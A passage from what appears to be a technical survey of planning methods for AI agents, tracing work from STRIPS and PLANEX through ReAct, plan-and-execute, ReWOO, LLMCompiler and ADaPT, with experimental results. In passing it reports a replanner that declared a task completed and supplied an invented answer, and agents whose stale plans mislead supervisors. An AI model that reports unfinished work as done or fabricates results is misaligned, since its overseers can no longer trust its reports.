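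Fikes also works through a longer case on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its map doesn't show that two of them are already side by side, that an unknown box stands in the way, or that the door to the third box is closed. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unknown one, adds it to the map and tries the same step again by another route. When it arrives, the first box is not where the map shows it, so the robot takes a picture and corrects the map. The corrected map shows two of the boxes together, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. The closed door then makes every kernel false, so STRIPS plans a five-step detour through two other doors to bring the third box into the right room. PLANEX then returns to the original plan for the last push.

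Little and Muise have since extended this method to problems in which rules derive some facts from others. They simulated plans for eight types of problem, changed one fact at a random step and checked whether any kernel was still true. They report that their system could avoid replanning roughly half the time, but their detailed figures, for the smallest and largest problems of each type, are mostly lower and range from about 0.2% to 72%. The rate was close to zero in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, because the kernels had to include every basic fact and so nearly any change forced replanning. Kernels are most useful when much of the world is irrelevant to the rest of the plan.

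### Causal links and task networks

The SRI group built a triangle table after STRIPS had fixed the order of the steps. Other planners record the reasons for steps while they plan and use them to decide the order. A *causal link* records that one step produces a fact that a later step needs, such as "Validate produces *tests pass* for Submit". One cell of the triangle table holds the same information. Planners with causal links usually build *partial-order plans*, which put two steps in order only if there is a reason to. Suppose the agent must also correct a comment in the pricing file and write a release note. Correcting the comment is an edit, so doing it between Validate and Submit would delete "tests pass" and break the link. The planner therefore puts it before Validate or after Submit. The release note breaks no link and can be written at any time.

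Hendler and colleagues, including Tate, trace the idea of recording links between one action's effects and a later action's conditions to Interplan, a program Tate wrote in 1975. When goals interfered with each other, Interplan had to consider fewer reorderings than earlier programs. But a planner can protect a link only against steps in its own plan, not against outside changes such as another programmer's edit.

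A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planner starts from a task, such as "fix the bug", and breaks it into smaller and smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. It uses *methods*, written by people, that describe the usual ways of carrying out a task. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines a method by its name, the task it applies to, its preconditions and a sequence of subtasks. One method for "fix the bug" might consist of the familiar five steps. Another, which applies only if the bug appeared with yesterday's release, might consist of undoing that release's change to the pricing file, running the test and submitting. In *SHOP2*, Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) compare methods to standard operating procedures and report that planners with this kind of knowledge have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than planners with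 only operators typically solved.

HTN planning also changes what counts as success. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) points out that the planner looks for actions that accomplish its initial tasks, rather than actions that lead to a goal state. If every method and precondition omitted the test, the planner could complete "fix the bug" without the price ever being checked.

When a plan fails partway through, the tree of tasks and subtasks shows what each action was for. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three programs that repair such plans. One of them, SHOPFixer, combines the tree with a graph of causal links to find the smallest part of the plan that it has to redo. The programs differ in which repairs they allow. Suppose a method breaks a task down into steps $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $c$ proves impossible after the first two have run.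 SHOPFixer and a second program, IPyHOPPER, can start the task again with a different method, so that the full sequence becomes $a, b, a', b', c'$. The third program, Rewrite, would reject this because no method produces that sequence from the original task. In the bug-fix example, an agent using Rewrite could not start on a patch and then switch to undoing yesterday's release unless somebody had written a method that included both.

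### Which tests a planner passes

A planner that returns only a list and a planner whose plan PLANEX carries out get quite different results on the seven tests.

| Test | Planner that returns a list | Planner with triangle table and PLANEX |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Yes | Yes |
| Testable goal | Yes | Yes |
| Action model | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency structure | No | Yes |
| Comparison of alternatives | Partly | Partly |
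| Governing action | No | Yes |
| Monitoring and revision | No | Yes |

Many modern planners return only a list of actions. Such a planner has a goal it can check and a full model of its actions, but its list does not record which steps depend on which others. Someone with the action model could recompute these dependencies. The list has no effect until a person or program acts on it, and without an executor nothing compares the actual results with the predicted results.

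Symbolic planners differ in how fully they meet the criterion of comparing alternatives. STRIPS explores several partial plans and predicts the state each would lead to, but it stops at the first complete plan that reaches the goal. SHOP2, the HTN planner that Nau and colleagues describe, fully meets the criterion when it uses its option to keep searching for the plan with the lowest total cost. HTN planners do less well on the criterion of having a testable goal, because finishing a task does not always mean making some condition true.

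PLANEX follows an enforced plan, so editing the plan changes what PLANEX does. If somebody deletes "tests pass" from the Submit row of the triangle table, kernel 5 stays true after the other programmer's change, and PLANEX submits the file without testing it again.

PLANEX also partly answers Agre and Chapman's complaint that an opportunity can be as good a reason to change course as a failure. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that must push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. The stored plan has blanks in place of particular boxes, which the group also used to turn old plans into reusable building blocks. PLANEX can therefore fill in the other box and continue. It would still miss any opportunity unrelated to the facts in its kernels, such as a much shorter way to reach the goal using actions outside the plan.

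### The cost of the model

All of this depends on somebody writing the model. SRI's test area had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, and describing a typical state of it took about 160 logical statements, not counting the operators. HTN planning also requires methods. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists the time needed to write them as a drawback and mentions several attempts to learn them from data instead.

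A planner's guarantees depend on a correct model of the domain. Researchers can prove that SHOP2's procedure returns correct plans for a large set of problems, but Nau and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a correct domain description. Its predecessor, SHOP, entered a planning competition in 2000 with handwritten descriptions. Mistakes in two of them caused SHOP to produce wrong solutions, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translates PDDL operators into a correct first draft of the description, although people still had to add the knowledge that makes the planner efficient. Repairing faulty models has since become a research topic. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of the topic by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati and a 2026 paper on using language models to make the repairs.

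Recording which facts depend on others can prevent some mistakes. If Nilsson and Fikes's system inferred from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it had to record that the conclusion depended on those positions. Moving either box then cancelled the conclusion, even if the operator for moving boxes did not mention it. Similarly, the bug-fixing model or a scaffold could tie "tests pass" to a fingerprint of the file, so that editing the file would cancel it without anyone having to remember to put it on a delete list.

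The bug-fixing model also contains a mistake that this would not fix. Validate adds "tests pass", but running a test does not make it pass. Suppose the other programmer's change did break the discount, and the program charges £20 when Validate runs. If the routine records the result accurately, "tests pass" remains false and kernel 4 is still the highest true kernel, so PLANEX would run Validate again and again indefinitely. Trying again worked for the robot that bumped into a box because its map had changed by the second attempt, but here nothing changes between attempts.

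Fikes and colleagues foresaw that an operator might consistently fail to produce its predicted effect. They suggested removing the effect from the operator, narrowing its precondition, or changing the routine until it has the effect, but offered no algorithm for any of these. None of them fits well here. If Validate no longer added "tests pass", no plan could reach Submit. A narrower precondition would have to require that the patch be correct, which is what the test is meant to check. A routine that always ended with a passing test would have to do the patching itself, so the most difficult part of the job would no longer appear in the plan. A simpler solution is for the test routine to remove "patch in place" from the stored state whenever the test fails. Kernel 3 then becomes the highest true kernel, and PLANEX goes back to Patch. But a person has to come up with this fix, because the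 operators are written as if every test passes.

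## Step-by-step loops and the status of written thoughts

A typical language-model agent has no hand-written operators. In the simplest scaffolds, the model chooses one action at a time, and any planning that people can read is in the sentences it writes between actions. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) described the format that many of these scaffolds still use.

### Thoughts as actions

Take first an agent that writes no thoughts. At step $t$ it has a context made up of everything that has happened so far,

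$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, meaning the text that came back from the environment. The agent picks its next action from a set $A$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges this set to $\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so writing a piece of text becomes one more thing the agent can do. A piece of text of this kind is a *thought*. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context:

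$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

The model then generates its next thought or action from the longer context. A thought can therefore affect the task only by influencing what the model generates later.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues got PaLM, a Google language model, to work this way by putting a few worked examples in its prompt, without training it further. In these examples, people had typed their thoughts between their actions. For question answering, the examples have a thought before every action. For longer tasks, the thoughts are occasional, and the model decides when to write one.

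For the online shop's broken discount, a trace might look like this:

| Line | Type | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | The discount fails for single items. First I will reproduce the fault, then patch it. |
| 2 | Action | Search the project for "discount" |
| 3 | Observation | Found in pricing.py |
| 4 | Action | Write a test for one £20 item with 10% off, and run it |
| 5 | Observation | Expected £18, got £20 |
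| 6 | Thought | I have reproduced the fault. Now I will edit pricing.py. |
| 7 | Action | Edit pricing.py |
| 8 | Observation | File saved |
| 9 | Action | Run the test |
| 10 | Observation | Test passed |
| 11 | Action | Submit |

### Is line 1 a plan?

The thoughts in this trace serve different purposes. "I have reproduced the fault" summarizes progress, and "Now I will edit pricing.py" states an intention about the next action. Only line 1 covers several future actions, so it is the only candidate for a plan. The thoughts that Yao and colleagues wrote for household tasks also serve several purposes, which include breaking the goal into parts, tracking finished parts, picking the next part, and using common sense about where an object is likely to be.

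A trace may contain no plan. The ReAct prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) instructs the model to give exactly one thought and one action per reply and not to plan multiple steps ahead. An agent that follows this prompt will write intentions and summaries but nothing like line 1.

Line 1 is fairly separable, since anyone can find, read and edit it. Yao and colleagues present editing thoughts as a way for people to correct an agent mid-task. But nothing marks the line as current, completed or withdrawn. By line 8 the agent has done everything in it, and it still reads "I will". If the fault had turned out to be in the payment code, the agent might have changed course in a later thought, but line 1 would have stayed in the prompt alongside the thought that overruled it. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that most thoughts follow up or refine earlier ones, but that one agent, RepairAgent,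 often contradicted itself.

The sentence does not state a testable goal. The test in line 4 can check for £18, but that test is a separate file in the project, and line 1 would read the same without it. Line 1 also lacks an action model, since it does not specify what patching requires or changes. "First" and "then" give the order of the steps but not the dependencies between them. A reader who knows about software can guess why the test should come before the patch, but the sentence does not include the reason. The trace also contains no comparison of alternatives. The model generated one plan, and sampling a sentence from a probability distribution is not the same as choosing it for its predicted outcome.

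For monitoring and revision, the loop returns every result to the model, which can respond with a new thought, but the scaffold does not compare the result with an expected one. If the other programmer edits pricing.py after line 10, line 11 can still follow unchanged. Yao and colleagues also describe a frequent failure in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions, much as PLANEX would rerun a failing test forever.

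The remaining question is whether line 1 governs action. No code reads it, so deleting it would not change how the scaffold runs, but it might change how the model behaves. An experiment would be needed to find out whether it does.

### The original results and the ablations

In the first experiments, run with PaLM in 2022, agents did better when they wrote out thoughts. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. It runs on a PDDL description, so the simulator holds the preconditions and effects of every action, but the agent sees only text. On 134 games, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time with its best prompt and 57% on average over six prompts. The best prompt without thoughts, which used the same kind of examples with the thoughts deleted, reached 45%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rates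 were 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without, against 59.6% for human experts. The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter, since the best ALFWorld result fell to 53% when the thoughts in the examples covered only the surroundings and what remained to be done.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tried to find out where the improvement came from. They kept the ALFWorld setup and changed one thing at a time in the two worked examples. One variation gathered all the thoughts into a single thought at the start, and another replaced the guidance with a stock phrase, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". They also replaced object names with synonyms, and used examples from a different type of task, such as examining an object instead of putting it somewhere. The table gives success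 rates in per cent, over 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Stock phrase instead of guidance | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions instead of guidance | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
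| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate examples that closely resemble the task, and that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. The evidence about examples is strong. Performance fell sharply for all four models when both examples came from another type of task, even though the task types share most of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put down one object and the task was to put down two.

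The evidence about the content of the thoughts is more mixed. With the stock phrase, Claude 3 Opus won 18 of its 60 games, down from 34, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Gathering the thoughts at the start keeps the planning and turns scattered remarks into something closer to a plan, such as "once I find the object, next I need to take it". All three GPT models did better with this arrangement, which counts against spreading thoughts through the trace and, if anything, favours designs that plan before acting.

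A journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added the comparison with no thoughts. One version of GPT-4 solved 70% of the games without thoughts and 26.7% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did better with them. The journal version also raised GPT-3.5-Instruct's standard ReAct score from 44.7% to 50.7% and left its other scores unchanged, so failed actions no longer look better than guidance for this model. In contrast to the GPT-4 result, *ReflAct* (2025) found that other models did better with ReAct than without thoughts on ALFWorld and two other sets of tasks.

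Some of these scores partly measure formatting. GPT-4o won no ALFWorld games under any condition, because it wrote justifications before its actions and the program reading its output accepted only the action. Verma and colleagues also report that the action following a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They take this as a sign that the models cannot put their thoughts into practice, but an invalid action can also be a clumsy attempt to do what the thought proposed.

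One trace in the journal version suggests that written thoughts can mislead an agent. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil and reached an empty shelf, but wrote that it needed to find another shelf because this one was empty. It then rejected the next shelf because there was a mug on it. It eventually proposed putting the pencil on a desk, and failed the task. When the agent wrote only one thought, at the start, it completed the same task.

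For line 1, the main limitation of the ablations is that they alter the examples but leave the agent to write its own thoughts. They measure which kind of thought is worth prompting for. They cannot show whether an agent that has written "first reproduce, then patch" would act differently if that sentence were replaced with another and everything else stayed the same.

### Models trained to think between actions

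One objection is that these models date from 2023 and 2024 and were copying a format from two examples, while developers now train models to reason and act in loops. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning on traces that alternate thinking with actions and observations, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards both completed tasks and well-structured reasoning.

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. Without the ReAct thoughts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, solved six fewer of 55 ALFWorld tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved two fewer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode solved three more. Differences of two or three tasks mean little, but they fit the idea that models that already reason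 before answering have less use for separate thoughts. On WebShop, three of the four models did better without thoughts.

The same experiments partly support the reply's claim about worked examples. Without any, GPT-4o's ALFWorld successes fell from 49 to 3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 49 to 39.

In a closer test, Mouseli and Moayedi (*Computation, Not Memory*, October 2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally flipped the lock on a random file and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The prompt kept the whole history of events, so the agent could always work out which files were locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. With reasoning before each action, between 1.4% and 2.3% did.

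Mouseli and Moayedi then tested the effect of keeping earlier thoughts separately from the effect of writing new ones. Over eight turns, deleting the earlier reasoning from the prompt made almost no difference as long as the model reasoned afresh each time. Over sixteen turns, keeping it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. In *DeepTool* (2026), where the model also thinks between tool calls, keeping earlier thoughts improved results on all seven benchmarks. Keeping old thoughts evidently helps on longer tasks, though probably less than writing new ones.

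Notes can also do harm. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and then an announcement showed that it had become locked. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were missing. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. The late edit in the online shop is very similar. A notice that the file has changed helps mainly if the model stops to reason about it, and even then it doesn't always help.

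The experiment also swapped one piece of reasoning for another, which the ablations did not do. When the researchers gave an agent reasoning written for a history that differed in the state of one lock, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. Filler of the same length did not reproduce the benefit of real reasoning. So for these models, the content of a thought written just before an action governs the action. However, the researchers swapped a belief about a lock, and a sentence setting out several steps might influence the agent's actions less.

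A sentence like "Now I will edit pricing.py" may only report a choice that the model has already made. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at many points as it moved through a grid with a locked door, and forced it to pick a direction each time. The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly commits to a direction, the preference had nearly always settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. The text as a whole still influences the choice, since reasoning transplanted from a different decision redirected the model.

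Training can also weaken the link between a model's written thoughts and its actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which a plausible but wrong rationale was inserted before each of 400 ALFWorld choices. The original model followed the rationale 81.75% of the time, and the specially trained model followed it 28.25% of the time. Such a model is less likely to act on its own bad thoughts, but editing its thoughts to correct it may also have less effect.

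The evidence is less favourable for line 1, which has to last for several actions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that ReAct agents looking for the cause of a problem abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases, even with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. Sometimes the agents lost track of earlier steps as the context grew, or settled on a cause too soon and skipped the remaining steps. In other cases, they sensibly dropped steps that new evidence had made pointless but never rewrote the plan, so a supervisor reading the trace could still take the old plan for the current one.

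## Plans written before acting

In a step-by-step loop, a sentence like "First I will reproduce the fault, then patch it" is one line in a growing prompt, and only the model reads it. From 2023 onwards, several research groups made the model write a whole plan before acting. Most of them also passed the plan to a separate model call or to ordinary program code. The form of the plan depends largely on which of these reads it, because a model can follow loose sentences while code needs something with fixed parts, such as a list or a graph.

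### A plan in the same output

In the simplest design, the same model writes the plan and carries it out. At the time, people commonly added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt to help a model solve arithmetic problems. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, checked 100 answers that GPT-3 gave to school maths problems with this phrase, and found that it had missed a step in 12 of them. They replaced the phrase with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also told the model to list the variables and take care with calculations, reached 76.7%.

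The model writes the plan and the solution in one response, and a second call reads the whole text only to extract the final number. The plan is therefore only advisory, since nothing checks that the solution follows it. In one of the paper's comparisons, the model did worse with a prompt that told it to list the variables but did not mention a plan than with "Let's think step by step". This suggests that asking for a plan helped, but it does not show that the solutions followed the plans. The scores are now dated, although *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) still uses the prompt as a baseline.

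### A list that code steps through

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, implemented the idea in *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023). A model writes the plan, code splits it into a list of steps, and a ReAct-style agent carries out each step in turn. That version could not change the list once the work had started. A later version, *Plan-and-Execute*, adds a *replanner*, a model call that rewrites the list after every step.

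In the published code, the program gives the executor the first step of the plan, along with the full plan for context. It then sends the replanner the user's request, the current plan, and the finished steps with their results. The replanner's prompt includes the instruction "Only add steps to the plan that still NEED to be done." The replanner returns either a new plan, which overwrites the old one, or an answer for the user.

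The code doesn't remove completed steps from the plan. It always runs the first step on the list, so if the replanner returned the same list, the executor would repeat that step. The code therefore enforces only one step at a time. The later steps are guidance for the replanner, which may rewrite them before they run. Even the first step is only an instruction to the executor, which chooses its own tool calls.

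LangChain prints a sample run in which the user asks for the hometown of the 2024 Australian Open winner. The first plan is to identify the winner and then find that person's hometown. After the first step returns Jannik Sinner, the replanner sensibly changes the second step to "Determine the hometown of Jannik Sinner". The next five steps fail to find the town. The replanner then outputs that the necessary steps "have already been completed" and gives the hometown as Innichen, Italy. None of the recorded results mentions Innichen, and the replanner has no search tool, so the name must have come from the model. The final step on the list, returning the hometown, never runs. This is one run with a 2024 model, but it shows that a replanner can report a task as finished when nothing in the program checks whether it is.

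The same loop is still in use. In CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent*, the documentation for another agent framework, the replanner also decides whether the agent has achieved the goal. In a guide by Daytona, whose product runs code in isolated sandboxes, a model writes a small program for each step, and ordinary code decides only whether to move on or retry. The code moves on if the program succeeds and retries, up to a limit, if it fails. It should catch every crash, but it would need further checks to catch a program that runs without crashing and produces the wrong figures.

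### Blanks for results that do not exist yet

A plan written in advance often has to refer to facts that are not yet known, such as "the identified winner". *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", lets the planner use variables for them. The planner writes pairs, each consisting of a sentence about what to do and a tool call whose result goes into a numbered variable. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) gives an example about the quarterbacks in the Super Bowl. Call E1 searches for the two teams, E2 asks a model for the quarterback of the first team in #E1, and a later call searches for the statistics of #E2. Code makes the calls in order and replaces each variable with its result. Another model call then reads all the plans and results and writes the answer.

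This saves a lot of text. A ReAct agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, whereas ReWOO calls the model once to plan and once to answer, apart from any tools that are themselves models. Suppose that the instructions, examples and question take up $B$ tokens, that each step adds $n$ tokens, and that there are $k$ steps. Simplifying the formulas of Xu and colleagues, the total input is roughly

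$$kB + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,n \ \text{ for ReAct} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2B + kn \ \text{ for ReWOO}.$$

With $B = 1000$ and $n = 200$, five steps take 7,000 tokens with ReAct and 3,000 with ReWOO. Twenty steps take 58,000 tokens with ReAct and 6,000 with ReWOO.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public question sets, using GPT-3.5. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. When they made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, fell from 40.8% to zero, often because a failed search sent it into a loop. ReWOO kept going because nothing a tool returns can change its plan, and its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 13.2%.

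The main weakness of writing a plan before acting is that the planner cannot use what the agent later observes. One ReWOO plan called for looking up a person on Wikipedia and then extracting the person's age from the result, which might not include it. Xu and colleagues also describe a household task in which the agent must put a vase in a safe. A planner that has not looked around the room would have to list every drawer and shelf where the vase might be.

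Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) replaced the list with a graph in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*. The planner in their system, LLMCompiler, writes numbered tool calls, and a call that needs the result of task 1 includes the placeholder `$1`. A scheduler, which is a simple queue and doesn't need a model, starts each task as soon as the tasks it refers to have finished. For example, to find out how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to overtake Apple's, the system searches for both values at once and then does the arithmetic.

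On 113 custom-written questions, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 Turbo took 16.7 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for ReAct. It cost less than a quarter as much and was about equally accurate. On WebShop with GPT-4, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct (26.7 seconds against 19.9) but succeeded more often (55.6% of the time against 35.2%). Kim and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to LLMCompiler opening all ten search results before choosing, whereas ReAct tended to settle on a product too early. The accuracy figures for ReWOO and LLMCompiler are out of date because they come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The savings in model calls come from the design, so newer models should benefit from them too.

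### The bug fix as a task graph

For the online shop's broken discount, an LLMCompiler-style plan could look like this:

```
$1 = search_project("discount")
$2 = write_test($1, "one £20 item with 10% off costs £18")
$3 = edit_file($1, $2, "make the test pass")
$4 = run_test($2, $3)
$5 = submit($3, $4)
```

This plan closely resembles the operator version. It has the same five steps and, unlike the two kinds of list, records which steps depend on which. It is also an enforced plan, because editing a placeholder changes what the scheduler passes to the tool. It is more convenient than the operator version in one respect, which is that the planner doesn't have to know which file contains the bug, because `$1` will pass on whatever the search finds.

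But the links mean different things. In the graph, `$4` tells the scheduler that submitting needs the output of the test run. In the operator version, a causal link says that the tests must still pass when the agent submits. Let $N(j)$ be the set of tasks whose outputs task $j$ needs, and let $F_t$ be the set of tasks that have finished by time $t$. The scheduler starts $j$ when

$$N(j) \subseteq F_t,$$

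whereas an operator $a$ is possible only when

$$\mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the set of facts that are true at time $t$. Within one graph, $F_t$ can only grow, because a finished task stays finished. Facts in $s_t$ can become false again.

When the other programmer edits the pricing file after the test, tasks 1 to 4 have already finished and `$4` still holds the words "Test passed". The scheduler therefore starts task 5, and the agent submits the untested file. A failed test would not stop the submission either, because "Test failed" is also an output. The submission tool would have to read that text and refuse to submit the file.

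The table compares the graph with the operator plan as carried out by PLANEX.

| What happens | Operator plan with PLANEX | Task graph |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails | "Tests pass" is still false, so Submit does not run | Task 4 has an output, so task 5 starts |
| Someone edits the file after the test | The checking routine removes "tests pass", and Validate runs again | Task 5 starts |
| Someone has already written a suitable test | PLANEX skips Reproduce | Task 2 writes another one |
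| The release manager closes the project | STRIPS adds Ask to reopen | Task 5 starts, and the tool presumably returns an error |

Line 4 has a subtler problem. It includes `$3` only to make the test wait for the edit, since the test needs the changed file but no text from the editing tool. If the planner left `$3` out, the scheduler would start the edit and the test together, and the test might run on the old code. Operators avoid this because they describe how actions affect the world as well as what they return.

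Kim and colleagues were unlikely to run into such problems because their main experiments consist of searches, calculations and puzzles. These tasks leave their environment unchanged, so a plan has to record little more than how data flows between steps. In software repair, by contrast, one step affects another mostly by changing files.

A planner could add a task just before submission to compare the file with the tested version. LLMCompiler can also send results back to the planner for a new graph, so the first graph could stop after the test and leave the model to decide whether to submit. The model would then receive the same outdated "Test passed" as the ReAct agent. It might check the file again before deciding, but the graph would not require it to.

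### Planning only after a failure

Writing the whole plan first can waste effort if the task is easy, and the plan can be wrong if the task is hard in an unexpected place. ADaPT (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) starts without a plan. An executor tries the entire task and ends by writing either "task completed" or "task failed". The task goes to a planner only if the executor fails. The planner breaks it into smaller tasks, usually three to five, joined by AND or OR. A fixed program then gives these to the executor, and the process repeats down to a set depth. To find a mug, for example, the agent might search the countertop OR the cabinet, and it opens the cabinet only if the first search fails.

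Prasad and colleagues relate this to hierarchical task networks. Here the model breaks down the task itself, so nobody has to write a library of methods, but the subtasks lack the preconditions that a written method would have. In a footnote, they explain that they use "planning" in its everyday sense of listing subtasks, rather than in the classical AI sense.

With GPT-3.5 on 134 ALFWorld games, a ReAct agent and an agent that wrote one fixed plan both succeeded 43.3% of the time, and ADaPT did 28.3 points better. On WebShop, the agent with a fixed plan succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 32% for the agent with no plan and 44% for ADaPT. These results are dated, but they suggest that writing a plan too early can do harm.

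In the bug-fixing example, the executor would first try to fix the bug by itself. If it reported success, ADaPT would never produce a plan. The late edit would not trigger a plan either, because submitting the file works and the executor has no failure to report. Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's reports closely matched the actual outcomes in their environments, but they cite other research that casts doubt on how well models can judge their own work.

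*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to a tree of agents. ReAct let an agent write a thought as well as act, and *ReAcTree* adds a third option, which is to split the current goal into subgoals and give each one to a new agent. The agent also chooses how to combine the subgoals. A *sequence* succeeds only if every subgoal does, a *fallback* tries them in turn until one succeeds, and a *parallel* group takes a majority vote. Despite its name, the parallel group runs its subgoals one after another. Because it uses a majority vote, an agent could report success at a goal when one of its three subgoals had failed.

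On 100 household tasks, ReAcTree with the 2024 model Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 31% for ReAct with the same memory. It was also slower, averaging 199 seconds against ReAct's 109 on tasks that both designs solved with another model, Llama 3.1 70B. The fallback groups seem to matter a lot, since success fell to 46% when agents could use only sequences. A fallback does not count as a comparison of alternatives under the seven tests, because the agent tries the options in the world instead of predicting how each would turn out.

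ReAcTree's memory is closer to a classical planner's stored state. It is a table of where the agents last saw each movable object, and code updates it automatically. But only the agents consult the table, and only when they choose to. The code that combines the subgoals relies on each agent's report that it is "done". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot correct a goal that an agent has split up wrongly.

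### Asking what remains

The designs described so far use models with no specific training in planning, except for a small planner that Xu and colleagues also tried. For *Plan-and-Act*, a system for using websites, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to plan and another to carry out the steps. Good example plans for websites were hard to find, so they took successful sequences of clicks and had another model work out a plan that would have led to each one. They then generated 15,000 more plans from those examples.

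Erdogan and colleagues tested the system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites modeled on real ones. A trained executor without a planner completed 36.4% of the tasks. With an untrained planner, the figure dropped to 17.2%, and they suggest that plans poorly suited to the websites confused the executor. The executor tested without a planner had been trained to work without plans, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. With the fully trained planner and an executor trained on more data, the system completed 43.6%. When the planner also rewrote the plan after every action, the figure rose to 53.9%. The planner had received extra training for this, so replanning may not account for the whole increase.

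Replanning can help even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an agent has to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can only include a step to find that person. Once the agent has opened the list of contributors, the planner can put the name into the remaining steps. PLANEX would not rewrite a plan because of a fact missing from the operators. A language model can use anything it reads when it works out what remains to be done, and nobody has to write operators for it.

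Calling the planner again after every action gives up much of what ReWOO saved. Erdogan and colleagues themselves call this inefficient and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan. PLANEX, by contrast, calls its planner only when no kernel is true.

A replanner can respond to the late edit only if its input reflects that edit. The planner in *Plan-and-Act* receives the current state of the web page, so it could react to a change that was visible there. LangChain's replanner receives only the finished steps and their results. In the bug-fixing example, those would be a located file, a failing test, a patch and a passing test, so the model could reason correctly from them and still be wrong to conclude that the only remaining step was to submit.

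### When planner and executor disagree about the world

Newer models still have this problem. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested planner-executor pairs built from recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on two kinds of grid puzzle. They had both models in each pair fill in the same short form about the current state, such as whether a condition for an action held, and used code to compare the answers. The two models contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs, while the executor departed from the planner's instructions in 31%. The 85% figure means little by itself, because a long run gives the models many chances to disagree and successful runs may include disagreements too.

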